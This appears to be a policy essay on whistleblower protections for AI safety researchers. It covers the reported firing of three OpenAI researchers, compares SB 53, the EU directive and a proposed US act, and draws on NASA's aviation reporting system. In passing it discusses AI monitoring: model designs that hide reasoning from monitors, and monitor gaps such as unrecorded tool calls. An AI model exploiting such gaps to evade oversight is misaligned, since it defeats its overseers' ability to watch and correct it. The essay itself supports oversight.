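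According to the Journal's longer account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the news site The Information reported on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security staff looked for the source of the leak. They questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR. Some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

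No one disputes that Korbak used both Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, and says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to.

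OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about what information the researchers passed on and why they lost their jobs. All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It did not specify the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private, according to its statement as reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem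 went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

METR was authorised to receive information for some purposes. OpenAI had invited it in, agreed on seven questions and appointed Korbak to help answer them. Balesni says he also had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. According to the researchers' letter, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he removed sensitive details before sharing material. But an employee can tell an authorised person something outside the agreed topics, or send permitted material through an app the company has not approved. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers passed on.

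The researchers' use of disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak. Korbak says that people throughout Silicon Valley use them as a basic security precaution. If so, OpenAI would probably have found the setting turned on even on the phones of researchers who had leaked nothing. The setting also deleted messages that might have cleared the researchers or shown that OpenAI was right.

OpenAI's public support for outside scrutiny is weak evidence too. In their letter, the researchers asked the company to keep its promise to embed assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its staff talk openly with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. Its later actions are more informative, but they are mixed. The researchers had feared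 that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. However, Apollo's assessors may discuss confidential matters only with employees on an approved list.

### The employees who stayed

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has a stake in the dispute, but it is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings. Its employees know that three people who dealt with outside safety researchers lost their jobs, and they may not know why. A cautious employee might avoid outside researchers altogether.

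OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by stating clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the letter asked. Anthropic set out such a rule in October, when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access". According to the Journal, Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures (the internal designs of models).

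Employees can follow a rule like that, but the exception covers the OpenAI researchers' main worry, that new architectures could make models more capable and harder to monitor. METR could test a finished model and notice that it wrote down less of its reasoning. But if METR had to rely on employees under this rule, it would not hear about a planned design while the company could still easily change its plans.

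Raising a concern only inside the company may not work either. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. According to their letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

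If this account is right, the two employees used the proper internal route and correctly identified a problem. OpenAI's later work on monitoring gives them some support. In October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. However, designing a monitor to catch an attack is easier after seeing the attack.

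### What whistleblower laws cover

In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreement.

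California has since filled part of this gap with SB 53. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed US act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
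| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act, including reasonable suspicions | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The company's internal channel or a public authority, and in limited cases the public | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager |
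| Remedy | A lawsuit, with court orders against retaliation and payment of legal fees | Set by national law; the employer has to justify the dismissal | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

None of the three lists a private assessor such as METR. A 2016 federal trade secrets law has the same gap. It protects someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not someone who gives it to a private assessor.

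The researchers might have a better case under SB 53 based on what they said inside OpenAI. They worked on monitoring its models, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, so the law probably covers them. Korbak had raised concerns internally, and Balesni had discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. If they could show that such warnings contributed to the firings, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons.

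But the warnings would also have to qualify under SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A researcher who warned that a planned design would make dangerous behaviour harder to detect might struggle to show that the design posed a specific and substantial danger of that kind. OpenAI would presumably reply that it had not broken any law and that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

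The proposed federal act would make some of this easier, because an employee could report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger even if the company had broken no law. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the bill through in late September by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but the bill has supporters in both parties.

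An employee in Europe can report to the AI Office through an online tool that the Office opened in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports, and the Office can use it to send follow-up questions without learning who the sender is. An engineer in California could use it too, but the EU's whistleblower directive protects people through the national laws of EU countries. If her employer identified her and fired her, she would probably have trouble challenging the dismissal under French or Irish employment law.

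The gap for contractors matters more now that outside assessors work inside AI companies. Suppose one of Apollo's six people at OpenAI finds evidence of a serious danger and wants to tell California's attorney general, although the contract forbids it. SB 53 would not protect the assessor, who does not work for OpenAI. The federal act would cover independent contractors, but it is unclear whether a court would count METR's staff as contractors, since METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment. The EU directive is clearer, since it covers suppliers' staff and volunteers.

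A legislature could add private assessors to the list of protected recipients. It would have to define them carefully, or anyone could set up a safety organisation and collect trade secrets. It could protect only disclosures to assessors who have signed an agreement with the company, or only disclosures to assessors on a regulator's register, and require the assessors to keep what they hear confidential. A register would be better if companies tended to sign agreements only with undemanding assessors. Either rule would have helped Korbak show that he was allowed to talk to METR, without protecting someone who leaked a design to a news site.

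### Why pilots report to NASA

American aviation has spent 50 years trying to get people to report mistakes to a system that could punish them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner on its way to Washington Dulles airport descended too early because of ambiguous instructions and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks before, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake because of the same instructions. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

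The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA has expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has run since 1976, with funding from the FAA.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. She reports the mistake to NASA, putting her name and telephone number on a separate part of the form. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and air traffic controllers, read the report and may call her to ask what happened. They return the part with her name, stamped with the date as proof that she reported, and NASA keeps no copy. They remove details that could identify her, such as the airline and the exact date, before adding the report to a public database. If they see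 an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it.

The date stamp helps the pilot if the FAA finds out about her mistake some other way. The agency can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within 10 days, the mistake was inadvertent, and she has had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA also can't use the report as evidence against her.

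The system's protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver also doesn't cover pilots whose mistake shows they are not competent or qualified to fly. These exclusions stop people from using the system to escape punishment for serious misconduct.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year about small errors that caused no harm, most of which the FAA would never otherwise hear about. For instance, if pilots at one airport keep confusing the same two taxiways, a few dozen reports can show that the signs are the problem.

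### What ASRS can't do

NASA warns users of the database that it can't show how often something happens. Suppose that pilots make a certain mistake 1,000 times a year and report 5 per cent of cases, so NASA gets 50 reports. If a safety campaign then persuades them to report 10 per cent, NASA gets 100, though the mistake is no more common than before. People who report also differ from those who don't. A pilot has more reason to report an error if she thinks that a controller noticed it, because she may need the waiver.

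The same problem could mislead an AI regulator in the other direction. If employees became too frightened to report, a regulator that only counted reports would see fewer and think AI companies had become safer.

People may also stop reporting if nothing seems to happen afterwards. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter that discusses recent reports, partly to show pilots that somebody reads them. But NASA can't order changes, and its staff can't investigate every report in depth.

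Pilots' warnings about the Boeing 737 MAX reached ASRS but made little difference. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, two American crews reported that the nose of a MAX had suddenly dropped just after they switched on the autopilot. Another captain complained about how little the flight manual explained. The reports attracted wide attention only after the second crash, in March 2019. MCAS does not work when the autopilot is on, so something else probably caused the two incidents. But they came within weeks of the Lion Air crash, so a specialist should have looked at them quickly.

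ASRS was also poorly suited to the people who knew most about MCAS before the crashes. It is mainly for people who operate aircraft, such as pilots, controllers and mechanics. A Boeing engineer who knew about the ten-second simulator test did not need protection from an FAA penalty and was more likely to worry about her employer, as did many of the authorised representatives who reported undue pressure.

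### A version for AI companies

AI researchers are in much the same position as that engineer. They have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so a waiver like the FAA's would not help them. A reporting system would have to protect them from their employer instead, by keeping their identity secret and giving them a strong legal claim if the company learns who they are.

The waiver could be more useful to the companies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on incidents that the company reported itself, which may discourage other developers from reporting theirs. A state could promise not to seek fines over a near miss that a developer reported within a few days. As in aviation, the promise should exclude incidents that harmed somebody or that the company caused deliberately. Critics could reasonably object that this would let large companies escape fines for reckless testing.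 A limit on repeated use, like the FAA's five-year rule, would partly address that objection.

Keeping a reporter's identity secret would be much harder than in aviation. Once NASA removes the airline and date from a report about a pilot who climbed to the wrong altitude, the pilot could be any of tens of thousands of people. An AI company might have 3,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps 100 work on monitoring. If an employee reported that a monitor fails to record certain tool calls during training, perhaps 10 people would know about the fault, and 3 of them would have complained about it to a manager. The company could find the likely author in an afternoon, even without access logs or the right to search employees' phones.

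Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a report may be easy to trace even without the company's name. Removing more details would protect the author but make the report almost useless. "A monitor at an AI company has a gap" could describe any developer, and an official would not know what to ask.

A regulator with legal powers could hide the tip by sending the same routine request to several companies. If the European Commission learned of the fault, for example, it could ask the roughly ten companies it questioned in August how they check that their monitors record every tool call, and request their latest test results. The company with the fault would have to disclose it or risk a fine for a false answer. The company might still suspect that somebody had reported the fault, but it would be less sure. This would be slower than a direct question and create work for the other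 companies, so it would suit a suspected weakness better than an attack in progress.

Perhaps a few dozen reports would arrive each year, compared with the 100,000 that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives. That is too few to reveal patterns as ASRS does, but experts could follow up each one. They would need to understand frontier models well enough to tell a serious fault from an engineer's grievance about a cancelled project. Some reports would be wrong, and a few might be malicious.

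An AI company would also have a stronger reason for secrecy than an airline. A pilot's report about a missed altitude rarely contains anything a competitor could use, but a report about a new architecture might be very valuable to one, and could even make AI more dangerous if it leaked. After The Information's article on Astra, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

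A reporting body could reduce this risk by asking employees to describe the danger without technical details that only a competitor would need. Its staff could use a regulator's powers to inspect the most sensitive material at the company, so employees would never have to take documents out. The body should also not depend on the companies for access or money. AISI has the expertise to understand such reports, but an employee might wonder how hard it would press a developer whose goodwill it needs.
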